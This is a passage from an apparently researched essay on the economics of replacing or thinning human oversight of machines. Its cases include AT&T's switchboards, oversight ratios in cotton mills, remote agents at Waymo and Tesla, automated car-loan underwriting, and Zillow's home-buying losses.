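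Customers did not abandon the floor completely either. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) found that a second redesign in 2008 stabilised the NYSE's market share and allowed the people on the floor to stay in business. Computers handled ordinary trading, while people concentrated on the opening and closing auctions and on crises. This resembles the policy of reviewing only the riskiest cases, where a person's time is worth most. The paper also reports that the NYSE did not have to cancel any trades after the Flash Crash of May 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, while rivals without a floor cancelled more than 15,000. The stable market share suggests that the exchange could afford a limited human role, but it does not prove that customers chose the NYSE for its floor, since the redesign also changed the electronic side of the market.

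Once every exchange had automated, automation no longer gave any of them a cost advantage. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) model today's stock exchanges in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* and find that competition keeps trading fees low and exchanges profit from selling faster access. An exchange that removes a human step may gain customers from slower rivals for a while, but most of the savings on ordinary trades then go to traders.

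### Why AT&T waited

Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch to make these connections in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978.

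Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why AT&T took so long to automate its telephone exchanges. One early reason was that the machines were not good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s produced neither significant savings nor better service, while operators were fast and accurate. The machines took about another decade to match them on connection times and errors. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended mechanical switching for large cities and expected it to cut the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%.

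AT&T had built the rest of its business around operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped customers who did not know a number. Subscribers in large cities had an exchange name as well as a number, and a dial with only digits could not transmit a name. AT&T therefore assigned letters to the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange. It also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire buildings and teach the public to dial.

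Feigenbaum and Gross express this problem in a model. Each of the firm's activities, such as billing, involves two tasks, its own and the switching of calls. Automating a task saves α/2, and there is an extra saving of β if both tasks use the same method, whether manual or automatic. The cost of one activity is therefore

1 − (α/2 × number of tasks automated) − (β if both tasks use the same method)

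Suppose α is 20 cents, β is 15 cents and the starting cost is $1. The activity costs 85 cents when both tasks are done by hand. If the firm automates only the switching, the cost rises to 90 cents, because the machine saves 10 cents but its mismatch with the remaining manual task adds 15. If the firm automates both tasks, the cost falls to 65 cents. Automating one task alone is unprofitable whenever β exceeds α/2, even if the machines are free. Automating both is profitable only if the savings cover the cost of all the new equipment.

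A firm that wants to stop using human reviewers could face the same difficulty. If its billing and complaints departments rely on the reviewers' notes, removing the reviewers may raise costs until the firm has reorganised those departments too. A new competitor would have no existing departments to reorganise.

Once AT&T had solved these problems, the size of a town largely determined how soon it got automatic switching. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a network with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service grows with this number. In a big city, operators had to handle more exchanges and pass calls between them. AT&T feared that it would eventually need most of the young women in American cities as operators.

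Suppose a machine costs $100,000 a year and saves a tenth of a cent a year for every pair of subscribers. It saves about $500 in a town with 1,000 subscribers and about $1 million in a city with 45,000. It pays for itself only above about 14,000 subscribers, and halving its cost lowers that threshold only to 10,000. Small towns therefore had to wait for much cheaper equipment or for their own growth.

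The records fit this explanation. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some automatic switching, compared with 79% of the next 50 and 7% of those outside the largest 500. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 inhabitants when it became the last place to automate. Towns where more young women had jobs did not automate earlier, which suggests that a general shortage of workers was not the main cause.

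Automation removed fewer jobs than the engineers had predicted. In cities with up to 100,000 people, it cut the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%. AT&T still needed operators for long-distance calls, emergencies and enquiries. Those who remained were older on average, probably because the remaining work was harder. AT&T also hired more mechanics and clerks, so it saved less than the wages of the operators it replaced.

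### Monopoly and the independent companies

AT&T could delay automation partly because few customers had anywhere else to go. A 1913 settlement with the US government had effectively made it a regulated monopoly. But Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this explains the delay. Regulators limited AT&T's return on capital, which gave it a reason to invest more, since it could use the cost of new equipment to justify higher prices. AT&T also had more to gain from automating its large network than competitors would have had if they had split its subscribers among them.

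Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its telephone exchanges, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991, so the delay was not peculiar to AT&T or to American regulation. These cases are weaker evidence about competition, because state-owned postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries and faced little more pressure from rivals than AT&T did.

The United States had competition before 1913. Thousands of independent companies entered the market after the original telephone patents expired in 1894, and some of them installed Strowger's switches long before AT&T did. AT&T still served almost 80% of American telephones by 1932, which suggests that replacing operators was not a decisive advantage.

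The independents' advantage was small at first. They used the switches especially in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to provide an operator around the clock. The switches could work at night, but they saved little in wages because these exchanges employed few people. In the cities, where the potential savings were large, the early machines did not clearly outperform AT&T's operators.

AT&T also refused to connect its network to those of companies outside its system. Suppose AT&T serves 8,000 of a city's 10,000 telephones and an independent company with automatic switching serves the other 2,000. A customer who leaves AT&T for the independent can call about 2,000 people instead of 8,000. Cheaper or faster call switching would hardly make up for that. In the Bund market, the same preference for the larger network had protected LIFFE for years, but the German banks could send their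 orders to Frankfurt together, whereas telephone subscribers had no similar way to move as a group.

AT&T also bought many of the independents and gained experience with their equipment. Its engineers had already studied Strowger exchanges in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and two towns in Massachusetts in 1904. Feigenbaum and Gross did not set out to measure why the independents failed, so their evidence does not show the relative importance of the refusal to connect, the acquisitions and the weakness of the early machines. All three gave AT&T time to let its rivals try out the new technology and to adopt it once it worked. LIFFE, by contrast, had lost the Bund by the time it changed.

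## How many machines can one person watch?

A firm can keep its overseers and still cut what they cost by giving each of them more machines. The number of machines per person is the oversight ratio:

oversight cost per machine-hour = hourly wage / oversight ratio

An overseer who costs $30 an hour adds $30 to the cost of each machine-hour if they watch one machine, $3 if they watch ten and 75 cents if they watch 40. Going from one machine to ten saves $27 per machine-hour, but going from ten to 40 saves only another $2.25. A rival with no overseers therefore has little cost advantage over a firm whose overseers each watch many machines.

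Assigning more machines to each person saves less than it appears to if the person has to find faults by watching. Suppose checking one machine takes six seconds and a fault does harm after a minute. A person with ten machines can check them all every minute and catch every fault. With 40 machines, a round takes four minutes, so the person catches about a quarter of the faults. Oversight then costs a quarter as much per machine, but the cost per fault caught is unchanged. Adding machines per person saves money without losing protection only if each machine stops or sounds an alarm when something goes wrong.

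### When several machines stop at once

Even a machine that signals for help may have to wait for it, because the attendant may be busy with another one. In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, this is the machine-interference problem. Suppose a machine runs for 50 minutes on average before it needs help, and helping it takes five minutes on average. Both times vary at random. Let r be the helping time divided by the running time, here 0.1, and let N be the number of machines per attendant. The solution uses a quantity S that builds up one machine at a time:

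S(N) = 1 + N × r × S(N − 1), starting from S(0) = 1

The attendant is free for a share 1/S(N) of the time, and the average number of machines running is (1 − 1/S(N)) / r. If the attendant costs $30 an hour and each machine costs $10 an hour whether it runs or not, the results are:

| Machines per attendant | Average share of machines running | Share of time the attendant is free | Cost per hour of running |
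|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% | $44.00 |
| 5 | 87% | 56% | $18.35 |
| 9 | 81% | 27% | $16.51 |
| 15 | 64% | 4% | $18.68 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.2% | $23.04 |

Costs are lowest when one attendant watches nine machines. The attendant is then idle about a quarter of the time, but adding machines to fill that time would lose the firm money. Doubling the wage to $60 raises the lowest-cost number only to 11, while halving the frequency of stoppages raises it to 16. A firm that wants each attendant to watch more machines therefore does better to reduce stoppages than to respond to wages alone.

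Large firms have an advantage here. Two attendants who share 20 machines keep 83% of them running, compared with 79% if each attendant has ten of their own, because one can help when the other is busy.

### Looms per weaver

Cotton mills faced this problem for a century. In a power loom, a shuttle carries a thread called the weft back and forth across a sheet of long threads called the warp, and each crossing is a pick. Weavers replaced the bobbin in the shuttle when it ran out of thread, mended broken threads and restarted the loom. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, collected records from American mills that made similar coarse cloth:

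| Year | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom-hour | Yards per weaver-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 (handloom) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1835 | 1.84 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 1855 | 3.43 | 3.8 | 13.0 |
| 1879 (water-powered mills) | 5.08 | 3.7 | 18.9 |
| 1901 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 37.2 |

Rising wages explain little of this. Unskilled wages grew 2.3-fold over the century while the cost of a loom and its power stayed about the same, but Bessen estimates that this change in relative costs would have increased the number of looms per weaver by only 12%. The effect is small because extra looms soon spend too much time waiting, as in the example above.

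Better machines and more skilled weavers explain the rest. Output per weaver-hour grew by about 3.2% a year over the century. Bessen attributes about 2.1 percentage points of that to inventions and other changes, and 1.0 point to what weavers learned on the job. Learning mattered much more between 1835 and 1855. The Lawrence Company in Lowell, Massachusetts, used largely the same looms throughout, yet output per weaver grew by 2.9% a year, and inventions account for at most 0.3 points of that growth.

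The company paid for this learning in lost output. In 1842, during a depression, it gave its weavers three looms each instead of two. The weavers could not keep up, so the Lowell mills slowed the looms by about 15%. The looms took around a year and a half to return to their old speed, and the company lost about 15% of one year's output per loom. Bessen argues that the change would not have been profitable earlier. By 1842 cloth had become cheaper relative to wages, which made the lost output less costly, and weavers stayed in the job longer, which gave the company more time to benefit from their skill.

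Weavers' output showed no clear rise until early 1844, when they had had time to learn. Some historians believe that the mills just made weavers work harder, but Bessen argues that output would then have been highest in June and July 1842, before the company cut the pay per piece. Weavers may well have worked harder too, but the extra effort seems to have raised output only once they had the skill.

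Much of a weaver's skill lay in needing to watch the looms less. *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), the published version of the study, attributes most of the apparent shift towards saving labour to better workers, who spent less time monitoring their looms. Early in the nineteenth century, a weaver with one power loom spent 70–75% of the time watching it. By 1900, a weaver with eight looms spent about 20% of the time watching them, or roughly a minute and a half per loom an hour.

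### Looms that stopped themselves

Weavers could watch less partly because looms increasingly stopped on their own. One early device, the protector, stopped the loom if the shuttle was out of place after a pass. Without it, the loom could drive its comb into a stuck shuttle and break hundreds of threads, which took about 50 minutes to repair.

The weft fork stopped the loom when the weft broke or ran out. Before mills had it, a loom kept running without thread until the weaver noticed and wound it back. Bessen assumes that noticing took about four seconds for each loom the weaver tended. A weaver with four looms running at 150 picks a minute would have had to undo about 40 picks each time. The device was therefore worth more to mills where each weaver tended many looms, and it also let less skilled weavers tend that many. Weft forks existed by the 1830s, but few American mills used them before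 the 1870s.

Stopping a loom automatically when a warp thread broke was harder, because a loom had about 1,800 warp threads and the device needed a loop around each one. Threading the loops took time and the loops made breaks more likely, so in coarse cloth the extra preparation cancelled most of the saving in weavers' labour. A firm should weigh the cost of automatic fault detection against the wages it saves.

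The Northrop loom, which American mills first used in 1895, also dealt with the most frequent interruption by replacing empty bobbins itself. On an ordinary loom running at 130 picks a minute, a bobbin ran out about every seven minutes. Combined with a warp stop, the Northrop loom could run unwatched until a thread broke. The Toyoda Type G, introduced in Japan in 1924, similarly changed shuttles without stopping and halted when a thread broke. The weaver's job became repairing faults that the loom had already detected. But a stop device detects only the faults its designer had in mind, so mills still needed people to inspect the cloth for others.

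The Northrop loom contributed little to the figures in the table, since it made up only 6.5% of American looms in 1899.

### Which mills lost their markets

New England's cotton mills had the highest oversight ratio, but that did not decide the competition. Clark (1987), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, found that in 1910 one New England cotton worker did as much work as 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German ones or nearly six in Greece, Japan, India or China. New England still lost most of its cotton industry to the American South over the following decades, and Britain lost most of its cloth exports between the world wars. Japan, which started out as a net importer, became the world's largest exporter.

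Low wages are a large part of the explanation. A Japanese mill that employed six people to do one New Englander's work still had lower labour costs if it paid each of them less than a sixth of the New Englander's wage. But low wages cannot explain why Japan pulled ahead of India, where wages were also low and mills employed about as many people for the same work in 1910. *Why Nations Fail* (Wolcott and Clark, 1999) compares the two industries between 1890 and 1938, when Japan grew quickly and India stagnated. Bombay's mill managers made decisions no worse than those of Japanese managers on any dimension the two economists could measure, although many people blamed India's managers for the stagnation.

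Poor yarn could also have forced some mills to employ more people, since cheap cotton breaks more often. Clark rejects this explanation because the same mills were also overstaffed in processes that cotton quality did not affect. He also rules out differences in technology, management and training, which leaves local culture as the explanation. Bessen thinks Clark dismissed training too soon, because Clark measured workers' experience and not what they had learned. A weaver could spend ten years running two looms without learning to run four. In Britain, unions resisted giving each weaver more looms, and mills ran their looms faster instead.

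India taxed imported cloth heavily in the 1930s, and Japanese cloth more than British, so sales there depended on tariffs as well as costs. Market shares are therefore weak evidence of how much a high oversight ratio helped a firm. They do show that a firm with a low ratio can survive, and even outcompete its rivals, if its wages are low enough.

### Waymo's remote agents

Robotaxi operators employ people in remote centres to help their driverless cars. Seven companies, including the driverless-truck operator Aurora (2026), answered questions from the US senator Edward Markey about this work. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, gave the most useful figures. Its *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, or for somewhat fewer counting only the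 cars on the road at a given moment. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time employees.

Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride used an average of up to 1.8 minutes of an agent's time. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is roughly 88 cents a ride, or 9 cents for each mile the fleet drove. The true figure is probably lower because about half of the agents work in the Philippines. However, the estimate leaves out managers and the crews who recover stranded cars.

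A safety monitor who sits in the car costs far more than a remote agent. Waymo's cars drove about ten miles per ride, including the miles between passengers. If they averaged 12 miles an hour, each ride took up 50 minutes of a car's time, and a monitor paid $30 an hour would have added $25 to the cost of the ride, or $2.50 a mile. Moving from one monitor per car to one remote agent per 43 cars would therefore save about $24 a ride. Removing the remote agents as well would save less than $1 more per ride.

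Waymo can reach this ratio because its agents do not watch the cars. When a car encounters something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, its software sends a request to the next free agent, who might confirm what the cameras show or suggest a path. Waymo told Markey in its letter that this usually takes seconds, and that the car keeps control throughout and can reject the advice. It also said that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Zoox, another robotaxi company, said in a similar submission that its staff are outside the loop until a car sends them a request.

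Like the self-stopping loom, this arrangement misses errors that the machine itself doesn't detect. Waymo's agents mainly keep cars from getting stuck. They don't help cars avoid collisions, which happen too fast. If the software misjudges a pedestrian without registering any uncertainty, no agent will correct it, so the catch rate for such errors is zero. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on the software. According to Waymo, it had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles.

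### Waiting and growth

Robotaxi operators also face the machine-interference problem. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Waymo forecasts requests by city and time of day to decide how many agents it needs.

Waymo's agents seem to have time to spare on an ordinary day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from regulators' data that remote staff helped Waymo's cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week would need help about 19,600 times a week, or once for every 36 minutes of an agent's shift. Agents also have other duties, such as checking whether a car is clean and dealing with collisions, and the queueing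 example gives a reason to leave them some slack.

The slack matters most when many cars need help for the same reason, a case the simple formula does not allow for. If a power cut knocked out a city's traffic lights and 300 cars sent requests at once, each taking two minutes to answer, 70 agents would need more than eight minutes to answer them all, and the stationary cars could block many streets in that time.

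Better software reduces the need for help. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and steering around obstacles. Waymo told Markey that its cars were sending fewer requests per mile. In the California data, however, the rate of help was the same in the second and third quarters.

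Remote help increased from about 3.3 to 4 times per 100 rides. Hubbard explains that remote help depends on miles driven, and 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1%. A company can therefore lose part of the benefit of a high oversight ratio by sending out more cars than its customers need.

Waymo's growth will test the ratio. The company had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At one agent per 43 vehicles, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 agents on duty. Pooling agents across a larger fleet should reduce that number, unless the new cities prove harder for the cars.

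### Tesla takes the monitor out of the car

Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and an employee on board each one, so it had at most one car per overseer. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported in August 2026 that the Austin cars appeared to be running without supervision. The Cybercab, Tesla's newer two-seat model, has no steering wheel or pedals, so a monitor on board could not drive it.

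Tesla's remote operators also wait for requests, but they can do more than Waymo's: as a last resort, they can drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. This avoids sending someone to fetch a stranded car, but it ties up one operator for each car being driven. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical newsletter, counts five interventions by Tesla's remote operators in recent federal crash reports.

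Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised the whole industry for a "stunning lack of transparency" about its remote staff. Tesla did not tell Markey how many remote operators it employs, so outsiders cannot work out its ratio of operators to vehicles. Waymo also treats its official ratios as confidential, but it published the two numbers needed for an estimate.

The size of Tesla's fleet is also uncertain. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) puts it at more than 1,300 vehicles in early December 2026, citing a website that combines public data with riders' sightings. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had recorded only 518 of the Cybercabs registered in the state. In September, *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported that just eight cars had been active in Austin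 over a week. A car that is registered but parked needs no overseer, so dividing the whole fleet by the number of staff would make an operator look more efficient than it is.

### Do operators with fewer people gain riders?

Waymo, which had already taken human drivers out of its cars, is far ahead of Tesla. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and a million six weeks later (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Tesla was therefore adding about 100,000 miles a week, a fortieth of Waymo's weekly mileage in February. By December Tesla had reached 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that the total may include supervised ones. Waymo had passed 200 million by August.

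This does not prove that having fewer people per car brings in more riders. Reliable software lets a company both remove the monitors and expand, so staffing cuts and growth would go together even if riders did not care about the price. Still, an operator that must add $25 to the cost of every ride can hardly grow large, and Tesla's fleet grew from about a dozen cars to more than a thousand as the company moved away from supervised rides.

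Differences between remote centres matter much less. If a rival had one agent for every 20 cars, its remote staff would cost about $1.90 a ride at the same wage, a dollar more than Waymo's. The rival could lose sales in a price war, but riders also care about where they can go. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides in July and August averaged 288,000 a week, 9% below June. After freeway trips resumed, rides rose to about 357,000 a week in September.

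## When did full automation do worse than keeping people?

Car lending offers the best evidence, because some lenders use both software and people to decide on the same kind of loan. The software did better in ordinary times. After the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020, loans it approved seem to have defaulted more often than loans that people approved, though the evidence is weaker. Home buying and car making offer rougher comparisons, in which it is hard to tell bad automation from bad management.

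### Car loans in ordinary times

An American who buys a car on credit usually gets the loan through the dealer, who sends the application to several lenders and chooses among their offers. At each lender, an underwriter decides whether to make an offer and what interest rate to charge. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a large lender that introduced software to do this job without human help. From 2013 the lender randomly assigned each application to the software or to a human underwriter. About two million applications led to some 140,000 loans.

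The software's loans earned a profit of about 29.1% on the money invested, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans, a relative difference of 10.2%. About 22% of the software's loans defaulted, compared with about 23.5% of the underwriters', a relative difference of 6.8%. The borrowers were risky and paid almost 19% interest on average.

About 41% of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the economists had to estimate the final profit on those loans. But Jansen and colleagues report in an earlier presentation that the software was also 2.5 points ahead on the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

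The profit figures leave out the underwriters' pay, so the software's advantage came from better decisions. On $10,000 of lending, 2.7 points is worth $270. Indarte (2021), whose discussion of the study shares its title, *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed.

The underwriters' pay may explain some of their mistakes. The lender charged risky borrowers more if the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Dealers prefer offers with lower rates, so underwriters who wanted to win more contracts had a reason to approve risky loans just below that limit. Many of their loans clustered there, and the software's loans at that point were 8 percentage points less likely than theirs to default within three years. The lender might have avoided some of these losses by paying its staff differently.

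The underwriters also had cruder tools than the software. According to the study's online appendix, the lender instructed them in its guidelines to sort applicants into risk tiers with set interest rates, while the software calculated each applicant's risk from an equation. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the software did better on risky and complex ones.

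Indarte points out that the data exclude rejected applicants, which makes it harder to confirm that the assignment was random. She also asks whether the result would hold for small-business loans, where lenders rely more on impressions that are hard to enter in a form.

The experiment compared software with people who worked without it, so it does not show what happens when people review the software's decisions. Jansen and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which human discretion slightly improved on a machine's lending recommendations. A lender could therefore gain by replacing its underwriters with software, and gain a little more by having someone review the software's decisions.

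### Car loans after the pandemic began

Lending software learns from past borrowers, so it may make mistakes when new borrowers face different conditions. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) tested this on American new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Lenders that bundle car loans into publicly traded securities must publish details of every loan, including whether software or a person approved it.

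Simply comparing loans decided by software with those decided by credit analysts would be unfair to the analysts, because lenders that use both methods let software approve the clearest cases and reject the worst, and leave the doubtful ones to analysts. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which the chance of an automated decision jumps. She found them at 720 for Nissan's finance company and at 660 and 700 for Volkswagen's. A Nissan borrower who scores 721 is hardly different from one who scores 719 but is more likely to get an automated decision.

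If nothing else changes at the threshold, then

effect of automation = jump in the default rate / jump in the share of automated decisions

Before the pandemic, crossing a threshold raised the chance of an automated decision by about 8.5 percentage points. If crossing it had also raised the default rate by 0.2 points, automation would have raised the affected borrowers' default risk by 0.2 / 0.085, or about 2.4 points. Khoei estimated how much automation's effect on default risk changed after the pandemic began.

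She also compared whole lenders. Some, including Capital One and Ford Credit, relied almost entirely on software, while others, such as Toyota's finance company and Ally, also used people. She measured how much each group's default rate changed after the pandemic began, and took the difference between the two changes as the effect of relying on software alone.

| Default within | Change in the effect of automation at Nissan and Volkswagen | Change at fully automated lenders relative to mixed ones |
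|---|---|---|
| 12 months | +3.6 points | +1.2 points |
| 24 months | +9.1 points | +1.9 points |
| 36 months | +14.3 points | +2.6 points |

Khoei found no statistically significant pre-pandemic difference between automated and human decisions at the thresholds. When she followed loans made up to three years after the pandemic began, the gap narrowed again. She attributes this to lenders gradually updating their models with newer data.

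### How far to trust the pandemic results

The estimates for Nissan and Volkswagen are too large to take literally. Only 2.7% of all loans near the thresholds defaulted within 36 months, so an effect of 14.3 percentage points would be several times the normal risk. The method divides the difference in defaults at a threshold by the increase in the chance of an automated decision. After the pandemic began, that increase was only about 5.6 points, so a 0.8-point difference in defaults is enough to produce the estimate. The range of uncertainty is about 2.5 to 26 points.

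Khoei found that automated loans came to do worse relative to loans that people approved, but they did not start failing in large numbers. The averages in her data imply that about 2.1% of loans made near the thresholds before the pandemic defaulted within 24 months, compared with about 0.6% of those made later, perhaps because government relief helped borrowers to pay. Her finding of no difference before the pandemic is also imprecise, since the method could have missed a gap of ten points in either direction.

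All three thresholds are below the median score of 759 in Khoei's full sample. She describes them as relatively high, which would mean that we can learn little from them about risky borrowers, and they are high compared with the scores of many subprime borrowers. The comparison of whole lenders covers the rest of the score range. In that comparison, defaults within 12 months increased by 2.6 points more for borrowers with below-median scores than for the others, for whom the increase was close to zero.

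Differences in loan terms also complicate the comparison. After the pandemic began, automated loans near the thresholds became larger, covered more of the car's value and carried higher interest rates, relative to loans that people approved. Khoei believes that analysts made smaller loans because they expected layoffs and knew that relief payments had inflated credit scores, while the software did not adjust. If so, the smaller loans are part of what the analysts contributed, because deciding how much to lend is their job. But the lenders may also have changed their standard terms for borrowers above the thresholds. Khoei shows that terms did not jump at the thresholds before the pandemic, but this does not rule out a jump afterwards. The higher interest rates may themselves have caused some of the defaults.

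The comparison of whole lenders has a different problem, because the two groups started with very different default rates. Before the pandemic, 2.2% of loans at fully automated lenders defaulted within 36 months, compared with 8.3% at mixed lenders. If government relief had halved both rates, defaults would have fallen by 1.1 points at the automated lenders and 4.15 points at the mixed ones. Automation would then have appeared to become 3.05 points worse, more than the 2.6 points Khoei found. She reduces this problem by comparing borrowers with similar scores and incomes in the same state and period, but the lenders could still differ in other ways. Her data cover fewer than 20 large lenders, so events at one or two could have influenced the result.

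The two methods have different weaknesses but point in the same direction, so the software probably lost some accuracy relative to people. Neither method gives a reliable estimate of how much.

Lenders can also respond to an unreliable model by refusing to use it. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), in *Models behaving badly*, examined an online platform for small-business loans in March 2020. Demand for loans doubled, but most of the lenders, which relied on statistical models, cut back sharply or stopped lending. This limited their losses from bad loans but meant turning customers away when more businesses were applying.

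Better models may stay accurate longer when credit conditions change. Gambacorta, Huang and other researchers found that a machine-learning model with unconventional data predicted defaults better than traditional models after a sudden contraction in credit. They compared only models, so their result does not show whether people would have done better.

### Why lenders could not simply switch back to people

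Khoei estimates that lenders that still employed analysts moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to people once the software became unreliable, though they could have moved many more. Analysts had been handling about 24% of loans at these lenders, so the shift gave them about a tenth more work. The estimate is doubtful because her regression table labels it as a change at the fully automated lenders. Her charts show that the share of automated loans hardly changed between 2018 and 2022.

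Khoei says the shift was small because the analysts were already working close to capacity and new ones take a long time to hire and train, especially during a pandemic. Even an experienced analyst has to learn a new lender's rules and get to know its dealers. Fully automated lenders had no analysts to send the loans to. Updating the software was also slow, because a lender must wait for new borrowers to repay or default before it can learn from them.

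A lender that wants human judgment in a crisis has to pay for analysts before the crisis starts. Suppose relying on software alone saves a lender $100 per loan in a normal year and costs it an extra $400 per loan in a crisis year. Keeping the analysts saves money only if more than one year in five is a crisis. That threshold would be lower for a lender with a less accurate model or riskier customers.

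### How Zillow priced houses

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 through its Zillow Offers business. Owners could sell quickly for cash, and Zillow made light repairs and resold the houses. Amit Seru, a finance professor quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, explains that such companies use technology to buy houses quickly and their own money to hold them until they sell. They therefore bear the loss if they pay too much.

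Zillow's process for making an offer on a house started with the Zestimate, its automated estimate of the house's current value. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a ruling by a federal court in Washington State, describes the remaining steps as presented by investors who sued Zillow. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate and recommended a price. Software then predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime, and Zillow made an initial offer.

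Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Zillow originally compared its software's price with one set by local estate agents, and a team in Seattle vetted the offers. Zillow scaled back both checks to send offers faster and cut expenses. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate as the initial offer in some markets, without a pricing expert.

The median error in Zillow's estimates was 2% for houses already listed for sale, but 6.9% for houses not on the market, or $27,600 on a $400,000 house. Sellers' choices make such errors more expensive. Suppose Zillow's software values half of a group of $400,000 houses at $380,000 and the other half at $420,000. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept only the high offers, Zillow overpays by $20,000 for every house it buys, even though its estimates are right on average. An expert who visits the house can correct some of these errors before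 the owner accepts.

### Model error or business strategy?

In early 2021, Zillow's software instead underestimated how fast prices were rising, so its offers were too low and Zillow bought fewer houses than planned. According to the investors, managers responded with "Project Ketchup", an effort to catch up with competitors. The managers added a percentage to offers across all markets, on top of the prices that the software and the pricing analysts produced. The court's 2022 ruling puts the average increase at 4% to 8%, while its *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) mentions increases of up to 7%.

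These remain allegations. The court has let the case proceed as a class action, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial is due in September 2027. But Bloomberg Businessweek's own source also said Zillow had deliberately raised its offers in the second quarter of 2021. Some competitors were becoming more careful at the time. Redfin, for example, had begun lowering its offers in March.

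Zillow's purchases more than doubled in a quarter. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 houses but sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. The investors also claim that Zillow had cut what it paid its renovation contractors, many of whom then refused its jobs. The median time between buying and reselling a house grew from about 50 days for houses sold in March to 84 days for those sold in October. Holding a house cost about $225 a day, according to a report cited in the investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), so the extra 34 days would have added about $7,650 per house.

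In November 2021 Zillow closed its home-buying business and said it would cut a quarter of its workforce. It wrote off about $304 million on houses it had overpaid for and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter (Zillow Group, 2021). The total came to about $30,000 for each house it owned or had agreed to buy. Over all of 2021, the segment that included home buying lost $881 million before tax.

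Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Fortune (2022) likewise reports that the software struggled to make accurate predictions in the overheated market. Bloomberg Businessweek's sources inside and outside the company instead blamed the way Zillow used its software.

The size of the increases supports the critics. Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. At that price, an increase of 4% to 8% is $16,000 to $32,000, which would account for at least half of the average write-off. However, the increases did not apply to every house, and Zillow would have lost less if the market had kept rising as fast as it did in the spring.

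Zillow's managers could overrule the software and, if the investors are right, they used that power to make the offers worse. Zillow is therefore a poor example of software failing because nobody could overrule it. Zillow had also weakened the checks by people who knew the individual houses. Those people might have caught a bad estimate for one house, but they could hardly have stopped a policy of paying more everywhere.

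Opendoor, Zillow's larger rival, also priced houses mainly with software. It avoided a write-off as large as Zillow's in 2021 and kept buying, but lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and many houses sold for less than it had expected. Redfin had been cautious, but it still closed its home-buying business that year. The sudden market downturn hurt companies that had managed their prices differently, so keeping more pricing experts might not have saved Zillow Offers.

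### General Motors, Toyota and Tesla

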